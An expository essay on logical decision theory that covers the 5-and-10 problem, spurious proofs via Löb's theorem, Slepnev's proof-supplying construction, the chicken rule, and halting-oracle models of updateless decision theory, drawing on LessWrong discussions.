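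Soundness still protects the agent from overestimating the action it takes because, as with the exhaustive agent, the theorem about that action gives its actual utility. The agent can only go wrong by undervaluing an action that it then doesn't take. Abram Demski made a related point to a reader who saw no difficulty because a human obviously takes the ten dollars. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it, but these beliefs are harmless because the person takes the $10 anyway. If an agent takes the $5 and has equally absurd beliefs about the $10, those beliefs can keep it from taking the larger amount.

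The danger therefore comes from comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013) contrasts three kinds of agent. A satisficer acts once it proves that some action achieves a fixed standard, say a utility of at least 7. It needs only one theorem, about the action it takes, so if S is sound, that action does meet the standard. A maximizer also needs theorems about the other actions. A "meliorizer" has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action yields more, so it has the same weakness as a maximizer. If the fallback would yield 10, a proof that it yields 1 can make the agent switch to an action that yields 5, and the proved statement is then true because the agent doesn't take the fallback.

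### The argument from Löb's theorem

The misled run is consistent, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the stronger claim that it happens whenever the agent has enough time to search for proofs, so that the agent always chooses 5. To state the argument, let P be the statement "A() = 1 implies U() = 5, and A() = 2 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose S proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof, prefers action 1 and returns 1.
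3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. "A() = 2" is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. S can carry out this reasoning from the source code. S therefore proves "□P implies P".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes action 1.

Cooperation between FairBots depends on the same theorem, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls that proof a simple application of it. FairBot searches for a proof of a single statement, so any proof of it within the limit determines its move. The agent above accepts many different theorems and stops early. Step 2 therefore doesn't follow, because even if the list contains a proof of P, the agent returns 2 without reaching it when the natural proof about action 2 comes first.

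Assuming that S is sound doesn't repair step 4, because the step needs an argument that S itself can carry out, and S can't assume its own soundness. An outside observer could use that assumption to argue that if there is a proof of P, the agent must return 1. If the agent returned 2, U() would return 10 and not 0, so P would be false and a sound S couldn't prove it.

The argument can't work for every agent. Let R be the statement "A() = 2 implies U() = 10, and A() = 1 implies U() = 0". If a proof always settled the action, the same six steps would also show that S proves R and that the agent takes action 2. Two readers raised this puzzle in comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant 2018), an earlier presentation of the same material. Demski replied that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. His agent first checks for a proof that taking the 5 yields more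 than taking the 10, and takes the 5 if it finds one. Only then does it check for the reverse. If the order were switched, the Löb argument would make it take the 10.

For Demski's agent, step 2 is correct. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof that favours the 5, whatever else it proves, so a longer search only gives it more chance to find the Löb proof. It may find both natural theorems and still take the 5. An exhaustive search is therefore safe only if the agent also chooses the action with the highest utility it has proved, as the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* does. Once that agent has proved that action 2 yields 10, no theorem with a lower utility for action 2 can make it take action 1. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, another of Slepnev's posts from March 2012, a reader noted that a long enough search also finds the natural proofs, and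 the reply was that these will "kill" the spurious ones.

Readers have questioned whether Demski's example was rigged. One commenter thought that nothing had gone wrong, since the program isn't claimed to compute the best action. Demski answered that somebody unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident, and that somebody had once seriously proposed something like it. *Issue with the 5 10 problem*, a later question on LessWrong, repeats the objection to step 2. Its poster distinguishes "P is provable" from "the agent finds a proof of P in a specific search", and argues that the agent's code doesn't support the step on the first reading, while on the second the example is about a strange agent that its programmer has "doomed to take at most $5".

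Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, identifies the gap more precisely. His version of the derivation assumes that S proves "A() = 1" and infers that S also proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 0". He marks the two steps that infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it. These steps can't always be valid, he notes, because the agent could then use the same argument to prove that it takes the other action. To justify them, the agent has to know something about its own search order, for instance that a proof assigning utility 0 to action 2, if one exists, comes before any proof assigning it another utility.

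### A searcher that accepts only one theorem

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, but for a time nobody had an exact example. In the discussion of *Decision Theories*, orthonormal suspected that a hostile programmer could lead an agent to a spurious proof by exploiting the shortcuts in its search. Nesov doubted this because a proof about what the agent does has to describe the agent, including whatever it reads, so the proof seemed bound to be too long for the agent to read. Slepnev then found a way around this obstacle and posted it as cousin_it on 25 March 2012.

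His agent receives a proof P (no longer the statement P from the previous argument) instead of searching for one, and checks whether it is valid. In the first version, the utility is 5 if A(P) returns 1 and 10 if it returns anything else. If P is a valid proof that some action a yields utility u and that no other action yields more, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it decides by some other method.

The agent requires one proof that covers the whole comparison, which is more than a single moral argument. This version can't work because, as Nesov pointed out, P would have to contain statements about A(P), and so a copy of itself along with other text.

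Slepnev solved this by adding a program, Q(), that generates the proof. A short name can refer to a very long output, so the proof only has to mention Q():

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P proves best(a, u) in S, for some a and u:
        return a
    return an action chosen by another method
```

Here best(a, u) is the statement that U() equals u if the agent A(Q()) returns action a, and is at most u if it returns any other action. Let X be best(1, 5). Q() goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. The definitions of X and Q() refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

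```
def Q():
    for each string s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in S of X:
            return s
```

Anyone looking at U() would expect X to be false, because the other action pays 10. But Löb's theorem shows that Q() finds a proof of it:

1. Suppose S proves X. Q() accepts nothing else and never gives up, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. A() checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
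3. U() returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because "A(Q()) ≠ 1" is false.
4. S can formalize steps 1 to 3, so S proves "□X implies X".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X.
6. Q() therefore returns a proof of X, A() returns 1 and the utility is 5, although action 2 would have paid 10.

The objection to the previous argument doesn't apply here. No other theorem can come first, because Q() ignores every other theorem, including the natural ones. S also doesn't need to assume its own consistency, because if S proves X, Q() finds a proof of X whether or not S also proves something that contradicts X.

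Nesov pointed out that Q() is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument and the agent acts on what it finds. An ordinary searcher accepts any suitable proof, but Q() rejects the natural ones, a bias Nesov called "motivated skepticism". With this bias alone, Q() might have searched for ever. But because the agent acts on the proof, the theorem Q() is searching for is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable.

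The same construction works for any available action, since one can write an X that states that the action is best and a Q() that searches only for that X. Slepnev concluded that a guarantee of valid output is not enough to make a mathematical intuition module safe, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. Although A() checks every line of the proof, it cannot protect itself without also considering why it received this proof rather than another.

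The program is far too slow to be a practical attack, since Q() has to search through exponentially many strings. Slepnev asked whether a program could instead write the self-referential proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and said he had tried and failed. A commenter called gRR sketched a program whose output would combine a proof of "if Q() outputs a valid proof of X, then X" with a proof that its output is valid, but nobody in the thread developed the sketch further.

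### How the fault could arise by accident

This failure can occur even if nobody deliberately designs a searcher like Q(). Slepnev changed U() so that it performs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof for action 2 now has to show that this computation finishes, which may require following it step by step. The spurious proof for action 1 hardly changes, because it shows that a valid proof makes A() return 1 and that U() then returns 5, so it can ignore the other branch. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is much shorter than the natural one.

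A programmer might then make what Slepnev called an "innocuous design decision" and have the module first check the actions that are likely to have short proofs. The module starts with action 1. While it looks for a proof that action 1 is best, it skips the natural argument for action 2, as Q() does, and it may return the spurious proof before it gets to action 2. Slepnev added that if the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 really is best, and the agent may choose it because of the same spurious proof. A good result in tests therefore doesn't show that the agent chose for a good reason.

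The example undermines the hope that the agent will find natural proofs first because they are simpler. *Embedded Agency* also notes that spurious proofs can be short and don't get much longer when the universe gets harder to predict. In the five-and-ten problem without the long computation, it is hard to imagine a spurious proof shorter than the natural one, but that doesn't show that none exists. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* thought it absurd that an agent could prove that U() returns 100 after action 1. Someone replied by quoting a mathematics teacher's rule that anything obvious should be easy to prove, and asked for the proof.

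A later post gives a different reason to distrust short proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that would have used proof length to identify what really follows from an untaken action. In its example, action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and anything else pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic has a short proof that it pays 0:

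1. Assume A() = 1. By the agent's code, Peano arithmetic proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
2. Peano arithmetic can confirm that this proof exists, so it also proves "A() = 1", and therefore "U() = 10".
3. By the code of U(), it then proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, so U() = 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This proof doesn't begin by refuting "A() = 1", because Peano arithmetic can't refute that statement. To refute it, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that some statement has no proof, and therefore that Peano arithmetic itself is consistent. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that action 1 would not have led to 0, however short the proof.

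### Forbidding self-prediction, or adding chance

The misled run in *Decision Theories* starts with the agent's proof of its own action. The series rejects forbidding the agent to use such a proof, because the agent can express the same fact in other ways. It might prove a seemingly unrelated statement about numbers that encodes its own output, and no program can recognize every such statement.

Another proposal, like Dmytry's small chance of error, keeps both actions possible. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant, Gurkenglas described an agent that chooses a probability p of taking the 10, where p is never exactly 0 or 1. The agent looks for a proven formula for its expected utility as a function of p. The correct formula is 5 + 5p. The spurious belief that the 10 is worth nothing gives 5 − 5p, and an agent that acted on this formula would make p as small as possible, say ε. It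 would then receive 5 + 5ε on average instead of the predicted 5 − 5ε, so acting on the formula would make it false, and the Löb argument fails.

Garrabrant answered with a case in which you and your twin, an exact copy of you, each face the five-and-ten problem, and you both get 0 if you choose differently. You derive 5 + 5p from a proof that you act alike, and 5 − 5p from a Löb-style proof that your twin takes the 5. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas takes the 5 by default. Both twins then take the 5, as the Löb-style proof requires. Gurkenglas replied that neither proof would exist, because the twin's choice also involves chance. Garrabrant's underlying objection was that the proposal separates the agent from its environment without saying how, and can therefore classify a twin's decision wrongly.

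### Searchers that list proofs by length

Q() is biased by design, so Slepnev's example doesn't show whether an unbiased searcher can fail in the same way. In the thread, orthonormal asked whether someone could write a U() that guarantees that a particular spurious proof comes first for an agent that lists proofs by length and acts on the first theorem that some action is best. He asked a similar question about an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev said he didn't know the answer to either.

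gRR tried to construct such a world program for the agent that lists proofs. Write M(a, u) for the statement "A() = a implies U() = u, and A() ≠ a implies U() ≤ u". In the first attempt, action 2 pays 10, and action 1 pays 5 if U() finds a proof of M(1, 5) within a large limit. gRR expected both programs to find that proof. Slepnev asked why M(1, 5) should be provable at all. Löb's theorem would require S to prove that M(1, 5) is true if it has a proof, and this isn't apparent from the code, "because A could find a different proof earlier". His cooperating programs, he pointed out, avoid this difficulty because they look for one statement only.

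The next attempt was meant to rule out proofs of rival statements. If U() first finds a proof of some other M(a, u), it returns u − 1 when the agent takes action a and u + 1 when it doesn't. Either result makes M(a, u) false, so a sound S can't have a proof of it within the limit. Slepnev replied that the agent can't assume that S is sound, since soundness implies consistency. gRR then tried to handle the inconsistent case separately, arguing that an inconsistent S proves everything, including "□M(1, 5) implies M(1, 5)". Slepnev accepted that S would prove this implication, but the argument works only if the implication is true, and a proof in an inconsistent system doesn't establish that.

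gRR also tried having U() search for M(1, 5) first and look for rivals only afterwards. This makes M(1, 5) provable, but for the wrong reason. Whatever agent is playing, U() finds the proof and from then on pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 really is best in this world, so the agent makes no mistake. gRR noticed this and withdrew the solution.

The last attempt gave U() a stronger system than the agent's, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. U() searches for a proof that A() = 1. If it finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't, it returns 10 for action 2. gRR offered an eleven-line proof that the agent takes action 1. In one line, gRR infers from a statement in favour of action 1 that M(a, u) is false for every action a other than 1 and every utility u. Slepnev gave a counterexample to this inference and received no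 answer. The line can't be right, because M(2, u) is true when u is the number that U() actually returns. The published argument therefore doesn't support the claim in *Decision Theories* that gRR proved that a malicious game can dupe an agent with a good inference module.

Slepnev had told gRR that the proof lacked a "compelling internal idea" and that manipulating symbols would only produce subtler mistakes. The main later result, by Benson-Tilsen, concerns a different agent, which has a halting oracle and tries the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order that it knows. The oracle lets the agent find anything S proves, so one can calculate from the order and the true payoffs which action the agent takes. An agent that lists proofs by length doesn't choose which utility comes up first, so the calculation doesn't apply to it, and orthonormal's first question remains open.

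## The halting-oracle model and the chicken rule

An agent that can learn in one step whether S proves a statement has no proof limit for a natural proof to exceed, and it doesn't matter to it which proofs are short. Slepnev published a model of such an agent in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The oracle is not enough by itself, because it puts every theorem of S within the agent's reach, including any spurious ones. The agent also needs a rule that leaves S without spurious theorems, and this is the first of its three steps:

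```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() = a implies U() = u" for some u:
            value[a] = u
        else:
            give up
    return the action with the greatest value
```

The agent first applies the chicken rule: if S proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes it. Slepnev's wording was "Play chicken with the universe", which recalls the game where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Second, for each action, the agent accepts a single theorem stating its exact utility, as the misled agent in the five-and-ten problem did. If S proves no such theorem for some action, the agent gives up, or, as Slepnev put it, breaks down and cries "because the universe is unfair". Third, the agent compares the utilities.

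The agent uses the oracle only to determine what S proves. For the second step, it can check whether a program halts that searches S's proofs for the first theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", for any u. If the oracle reports that the program halts, the agent can safely run it and read off the utility.

A() calls the halting oracle, and U(), which contains A(), may also call it directly. One reader suspected that this made the definition circular, because a halting oracle depends on a list of the programs that halt, and that list can't cover programs that call the same oracle. Slepnev answered that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether searches for proofs halt. Those searches are ordinary programs that don't call the oracle, even when the statements they look for are about A() and U().

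Nesov described the origin of the rule in a comment. Participants on a decision theory mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the theorems its designer intended. Nesov formulated the rule explicitly around April 2011, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He wasn't sure whether anyone had published a proof using it. A few days before the December post, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev, who wrote up the algorithm and the proof, confirmed this account.

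### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

The proof that the agent takes one box rests on two lemmas about the three-line U() for Newcomb's problem.

The first lemma is that S proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". The 2010 agent found the same theorems, and their proofs still follow the code of U() without using the code of A(). The oracle adds only one requirement. U() calls A() twice, so S has to prove that both calls return the same action. Slepnev thought it was enough for S to prove that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, though S could also contain a full definition of the oracle.

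The second lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42".

1. By the first lemma, S proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000".
2. U() can't return both numbers, so S proves "A() ≠ 1".
3. In its first step, the agent learns of this proof and returns 1, unless it has already returned 2 because S proves "A() ≠ 2" as well.
4. Either way, the agent returns an action that S has proved it does not return, so S is not sound.

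The same argument works for action 2. Line 2 repeats a step from *Controlling Constant Programs* that needed spare room below the proof limit. The oracle agent has no such limit, so the step always works.

If S is sound, it refutes neither action, so the first step returns nothing. The second step finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and can't find anything else. The third step returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000.

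One reader asked why anyone needs this proof when a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that his A() works for many world programs. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the natural proofs assign 5 to action 1 and 10 to action 2. If a theorem assigned 0 to action 2, S could prove that the agent doesn't take that action. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so S would have proved a falsehood. A sound S therefore has no such theorem, and the agent takes the ten.

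### Why consistency is not enough

In line 4, Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" instead of "unsound". A reader named Misha corrected him, pointing out that S is inconsistent only if it also proves "A() = 1". Suppose the agent asks about action 2 first. To derive "A() = 1" from the code, S has to prove that it proves "A() ≠ 1", and also that it does not prove "A() ≠ 2", since otherwise the agent would have returned 2 before reaching action 1. S can prove the first claim by writing out the proof of "A() ≠ 1" and checking it, but it can't prove the second, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

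A lemma posted later in the thread shows that consistency alone prevents S from proving that the agent won't take the action it asks about first. If the agent asks about action 1 first and S proves "A() ≠ 1", then S can confirm that this proof exists and deduce from the code that A() returns 1, contradicting itself. The comment claimed that the proof extends to the other actions, but a reply pointed out a gap. With two actions, a proof of "A() ≠ 2" shows only that S proves its own inconsistency, which a consistent system can do.

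For a concrete example of the failure, let S be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a system mentioned in the same discussion. Assume that S also contains a definition of the oracle. S is consistent but unsound. The agent faces Newcomb's problem and asks about action 1 first.

1. S contains Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so S proves □⊥, the statement that S itself is inconsistent.
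2. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves "S proves A() ≠ 1".
3. By the code of the first step, S proves "A() = 1", and therefore "A() ≠ 2".
4. S is in fact consistent. Having proved "A() = 1", it does not prove "A() ≠ 1", so the oracle's answer about action 1 is no.
5. The oracle's answer about action 2 is yes, and the agent returns 2.

The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. It never reaches the second step, so the payoffs don't affect its choice. In any other world program, it would also take whichever action it asks about second.

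### What S cannot prove about its own agent

Slepnev confirmed to another reader that S can't prove the second lemma. To prove that it has no theorem such as "A() = 1 implies U() = 42", S would have to prove its own consistency.

A long exchange in the thread began when a reader found it suspicious that everyone could see that A() returns 1 but S could not prove it. The reader argued that any system able to carry out the whole proof also proves "A() = 1", and hence "A() ≠ 2". If the agent used that system as S, it would return 2 in its first step, so the system would be unsound. The reader concluded that the proof came from an unsound system.

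The argument is correct up to the last step. No sound system can both serve as the agent's S and predict what the agent does, but one system doesn't have to do both. As with the 2010 agent, an observer can use set theory to predict an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic. An agent that reasons in set theory behaves just as well, but an observer then needs a system stronger than set theory to predict it.

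The oracle keeps S from tracing the agent's run, as it could with an ordinary program that halts. The agent's run includes the oracle's answers. S can confirm a "yes" by writing out the proof, but if S is sound, every answer in the first step is "no", and S can't confirm any of these. It therefore can't trace the run past the first question. S also can't prove that the agent takes a particular action, because that would refute the others, and S refutes no action.

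### Why the agent takes refuted actions instead of skipping them

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* already followed the chicken rule in effect, although the rule isn't in its code. If there were a short proof that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent could also prove that the action leads to arbitrarily high utility, which would give it a reason to take the action.

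Without a proof limit, the agent can't rely on this effect. If S proves "A() ≠ 2", it also proves that action 2 yields every utility, and there is no highest one. The chicken rule selects the refuted action before the agent compares any utilities. Benson-Tilsen makes the same connection using an oracle agent that has no chicken rule and accepts the first provable utility for each action. If the agent asks about an infinite utility first, only a refuted action passes the test, and the agent takes it. He proves that, in his model, the only other first question that guarantees the best outcome is one about the highest possible utility, if there is one.

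A commenter proposed the opposite rule, under which the agent ignores every action that S refutes and chooses the best of the rest. A reply called this a "kind of fatalist decision-making". If S proved that the agent takes action 1, the agent would take it without any reason based on its consequences. It would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do.

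This proposal has an even worse problem, at least if S contains a definition of the oracle. The agent skips any action that S proves it doesn't take. This follows from the agent's code, so for every action a, S proves "if S proves A() ≠ a, then A() ≠ a". By Löb's theorem, S then proves "A() ≠ a" for every a, and the agent skips all its actions. Under the chicken rule, a refutation leads the agent to take an action instead of skipping it, so the refutation can't confirm itself in this way.

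Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls the chicken rule a diagonal step and compares it to the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If a predictor could determine whether any given program halts, a program could run that predictor on itself and do the opposite of the prediction, so no such predictor exists. Less powerful predictors do exist, and an agent can avoid being predicted by them in the same way if it can work out what they would conclude about it. For the oracle agent, the predictor is S, and the oracle gives the agent access to all of S's conclusions.

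A predictor that is correct by construction, as a sound S is, makes no prediction about an agent that would contradict any prediction. The first step of A() therefore never returns an action. In Nesov's description, the agent makes itself just complicated enough that its own inference system can't reason about its decision. S still proves what follows from "A() = 1" and from "A() = 2", although it can prove neither statement. In a comment on his post, Nesov suggested that an event is a good candidate for one the agent controls if it is unpredictable outright but predictable given a decision.

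### A definition of "optimal" relative to S

The chicken rule allowed Slepnev to define an optimal action without a proof limit or a search order. If S proves an exact utility for every action, the optimal action relative to S is the one with the highest proven utility. If S is sound, the agent always returns this action. The definition would not work for an agent that is an ordinary program, because S eventually proves every implication about the actions such an agent doesn't take.

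Some readers hoped for another way to separate "silly" implications from serious ones, and one proposed calling "P implies Q" silly if refuting P, or proving Q, takes a shorter proof than the implication itself. Someone replied that tweaking the formal system could lengthen some proofs and so lead this criterion into traps built on Löb's theorem. Any proof of good behaviour would then depend on exactly how the system orders its proofs.

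The same reader noted that the theorems in the first lemma have proofs that ignore the code of A(), and wondered whether this is what makes an implication serious. Ignoring the code can't be a necessary condition, because the world program may contain disguised copies of the agent, and recognizing them requires a proof about the code of A(). The oracle model needs no criterion for serious implications, since a sound S contains no rival theorem for any action that has a natural proof.

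Another comment described the result in terms of possible worlds. Since S refutes no action, adding "A() = a" to S as an axiom, for any action a, gives a consistent theory of what follows from that action. The commenter first thought that this might solve a long-standing problem in reasoning about counterfactuals, then became less enthusiastic. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze would achieve the same thing. But to replace the agent, one has to find every instance of it in the world, and anyone who can do that already knows how the world depends on it.

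### Worlds in which the agent gives up

No computer can run this agent, because no algorithm can solve the halting problem. Later work produced finite versions and translated the oracle agent into modal logic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. Even with an oracle, the agent fails in some worlds.

Slepnev admitted that it is easy to write a world program in which the agent gives up. He intended the worlds in which it doesn't to correspond roughly to "fair" decision problems, in which the utility depends only on the agent's action, but he had no strong argument that they do. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic gives up on at least one fair problem, Slepnev's earlier example of a world whose utility is 5 or 10, plus 1 if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The problem is fair because U() can now compute this utility by calling the oracle, and the utility depends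 on nothing about the agent except its action. The agent gives up because it still can't prove an exact utility.

Slepnev again set aside unfair worlds, such as those that punish a particular algorithm. A reader thought worlds that penalize long computation were less arbitrary, since someone working on a cure for death, for example, saves more people by finishing earlier. The best general solution the reader could think of was an infinite table of decisions computed in advance, but in any single case even this would lose to a program written for that case. Slepnev said that Dai had a tentative theory for some of these problems, but Slepnev had not found it very convincing.

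Another reader suggested that if S doesn't prove a positive utility for an action, the agent should add the axiom that the action yields 0, for that decision only, and then choose the action with the highest utility. The reader reasoned that no value is privileged, so the possible values average out to 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Such worlds often arise from games where the players' positions are not symmetrical, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

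His caution was justified, because the proposal makes the choice depend on where zero is on the utility scale. Suppose S proves that action 1 yields 5 and proves nothing about action 2. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes action 1. Subtracting 20 from every payoff doesn't change which action is better, but S now proves that action 1 yields −15. The agent still assumes 0 for action 2, so it takes action 2. As the reader worded it, the rule even adds an axiom that action 1 yields 0, because −15 is not positive, although S has already proved that action 1 yields −15.

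*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (January 2012) points out a more technical condition, that the third step assumes the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, which have a standard written form. Real numbers have no such form, and even with a halting oracle no general procedure decides whether two of them are equal. The order of two real-valued utilities might also depend on what A() returns.

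The post solves this by having the agent look for lower bounds on utility, which requires neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. For a fixed number of steps, the agent collects theorems of the form "A() = a implies U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest bound. By the same argument as for the 2010 agent, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if S is sound and the search is long enough.

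A commenter preferred to bound each utility between two fractions and stop as soon as the intervals no longer overlap, which would remove the fixed number of steps. The post's author worried that S might quickly prove "A() ≠ 1" and infer that action 1 yields between 0 and 0. The agent would then take both boxes because 1,000 is more than 0, which would make the proof correct. The commenter answered that the chicken rule prevents this. Lower bounds therefore work without the rule but need a time limit, which an agent that follows the rule doesn't need.

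### Opponents that are not exact copies

The proof for Newcomb's problem also works for the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical agents have identical payoffs. Slepnev said he still had no good solution for other cases. In a discussion about writing up the result as a paper, one commenter rated games between different algorithms as moderately difficult and games with different payoffs as very difficult, with "no foothold at all".

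A reader suggested testing A() against a program B() that cooperates if and only if S proves "A() = B()". Slepnev sketched an argument that A() would give up and B() would defect. S can't prove that A() will get past its first step without following the chicken rule, because that would require proving that S is consistent. From this, Slepnev inferred that S can't prove "A() = B()" either. A commenter named Douglas objected that the same inference would apply to any opponent, including A() itself, yet S proves "A() = A()". Slepnev withdrew the argument. Commenters later tried several definitions of B() but didn't settle what happens.

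For some pairs of agents, the chicken rule prevents S from proving that they act alike. Suppose A() first asks whether S refutes cooperating, A′() first asks whether S refutes defecting, and their programs are otherwise the same. If S is sound, the answer to both questions is "no", so the rule doesn't select an action in either order. But the order affects what S can prove. If S were inconsistent, it would refute every action, so A() would cooperate and A′() would defect. An S that contains a definition of the oracle can prove this from the two programs. If it also proved "A() = A′()", it would prove its own consistency, which a sound S can't do. For the same reason, it can't prove that A′() cooperates if A() does, so A() can't prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation.

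## What the chicken rule makes the agent assume about untaken actions

If S is sound, it refutes none of the oracle agent's actions, so the agent can compare what they imply. Fallenstein interpreted this as comparing possible worlds, which are the models of S. A model of S is a collection of objects, with operations such as addition, in which all the axioms of S are true. S proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model, so the agent finds that action a yields utility u if U() returns u in every model in which A() returns a. The chicken rule guarantees that each action is taken in at least one model. If A() returned a in no model, S would prove "A() ≠ a" and the agent would take a, which can't happen if S is sound.

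The ordinary natural numbers are one model of S, and in that model the agent takes its actual action. It takes other actions only in nonstandard models. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove "not □⊥", so □⊥ is true in some model even though S is consistent. Such a model contains the ordinary numbers and extra numbers larger than all of them. One of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of "0 = 1", although nobody could write that proof down. If S contains a definition of the oracle, as the rest of this section assumes, the oracle in this model answers that S proves every sentence.

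Suppose that S proves an exact utility for each action, and consider a model in which the chicken rule doesn't select an action. No action has a second provable utility in this model, because S would then prove that the agent doesn't take that action, which would trigger the rule. The agent therefore makes the same comparison as in reality and takes the same action, so it can take a different action only in a model where the rule selects one. This means that the agent judges each untaken action by worlds in which S proves that the agent does not take it, an oddity that Fallenstein pointed out.

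A lemma from the previous section, which S can also prove, shows that □⊥ holds in every model where the rule selects the action it tests first. This is because S, in such a model, proves both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't. If the rule selects the action it tests second, S is consistent in that model but proves its own inconsistency.

None of this matters in Newcomb's problem. The agent considers taking both boxes only in models where S proves something false, but U() doesn't mention S, so the second box is empty and the payoff is 1,000 in those models too.

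### A world that depends on S

The following program is a variation on published examples, with the order of the rule's tests made explicit. U() calls the oracle to find out whether S is consistent:

```
def U():
    if S proves "0 = 1":
        return 0
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5
```

Since S is consistent, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5. Let the rule test action 1 first. The utility of action 2 follows in three lines:

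```
1. □⊥ implies A() = 1           an inconsistent S refutes action 1
2. A() = 2 implies not □⊥       from 1
3. A() = 2 implies U() = 5      from 2 and the code of U()
```

For action 1, let P be the statement "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose that S proves P and that A() returns 1.
2. If the chicken rule selected action 1, S is inconsistent, so U() returns 0.
3. If the rule selected nothing, S refutes neither action, so neither has two provable utilities. The agent compares 0 for action 1 with 5 for action 2 and takes action 2, contrary to the supposition.
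4. Only the case in line 2 remains, so P is true. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "□P implies P".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.

The agent finds 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. A program that simply returned 1 would have got 10.

If the rule tests action 2 first, the agent takes action 2 whenever S is inconsistent. So S proves that the agent takes action 1 only if S is consistent, and hence that action 1 yields 10. To prefer action 2, the agent would need a proof that it yields more than 10. U() never returns that much, so S would then also prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, and the rule would already have made the agent take it. S can therefore prove that if the agent takes action 2, S is inconsistent and U() returns 0.

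| Action tested first | Proven utility of action 1 | Proven utility of action 2 | Action taken | U() returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In both rows the agent wrongly expects 0 from the action that the rule tests first. The mistake lowers its utility only if that action is the better one.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what A() returns if S refutes both actions. The reply was that the order of the tests "doesn't matter", because this can only happen if S is unsound. That answers the question correctly, but the agent also relies on theorems, which have to hold even in the models where S is inconsistent, and in those models the order of the tests determines what the agent does.

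The order in which the rule tests actions can also help the agent. In Slepnev's example, action 1 yields 5, action 2 yields 10, and each yields 1 more if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic gives up here if its only assumption about the oracle is that the oracle never changes its answers. If its system also defines the oracle and the rule tests action 1 first, the agent proves by the same reasoning as above that action 1 yields 6 and action 2 yields 10. The 6 is wrong, but the agent takes the better action. If the rule tests action 2 first, the agent proves that action 1 yields 5, finds no exact utility for action 2, and gives up.

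### A wrong answer without a warning

In Fallenstein's example, changing the order of the tests doesn't help. Action 2 always yields the middle outcome, say 5. Action 1 yields 0 if S proves that the agent doesn't take it, and otherwise yields the best outcome, 10. A sound S never proves this about an agent that does take action 1, so action 1 looks better.

Fallenstein proved that a version of the agent written in modal logic takes action 2, and the argument also applies to the oracle agent. If S proves that action 1 yields 0, the agent won't prefer action 1 to a certain 5. It then takes action 1 only if the chicken rule selects it, which happens only if S has proved that the agent doesn't take action 1. In that case action 1 does yield 0. The statement "action 1 yields 0" is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

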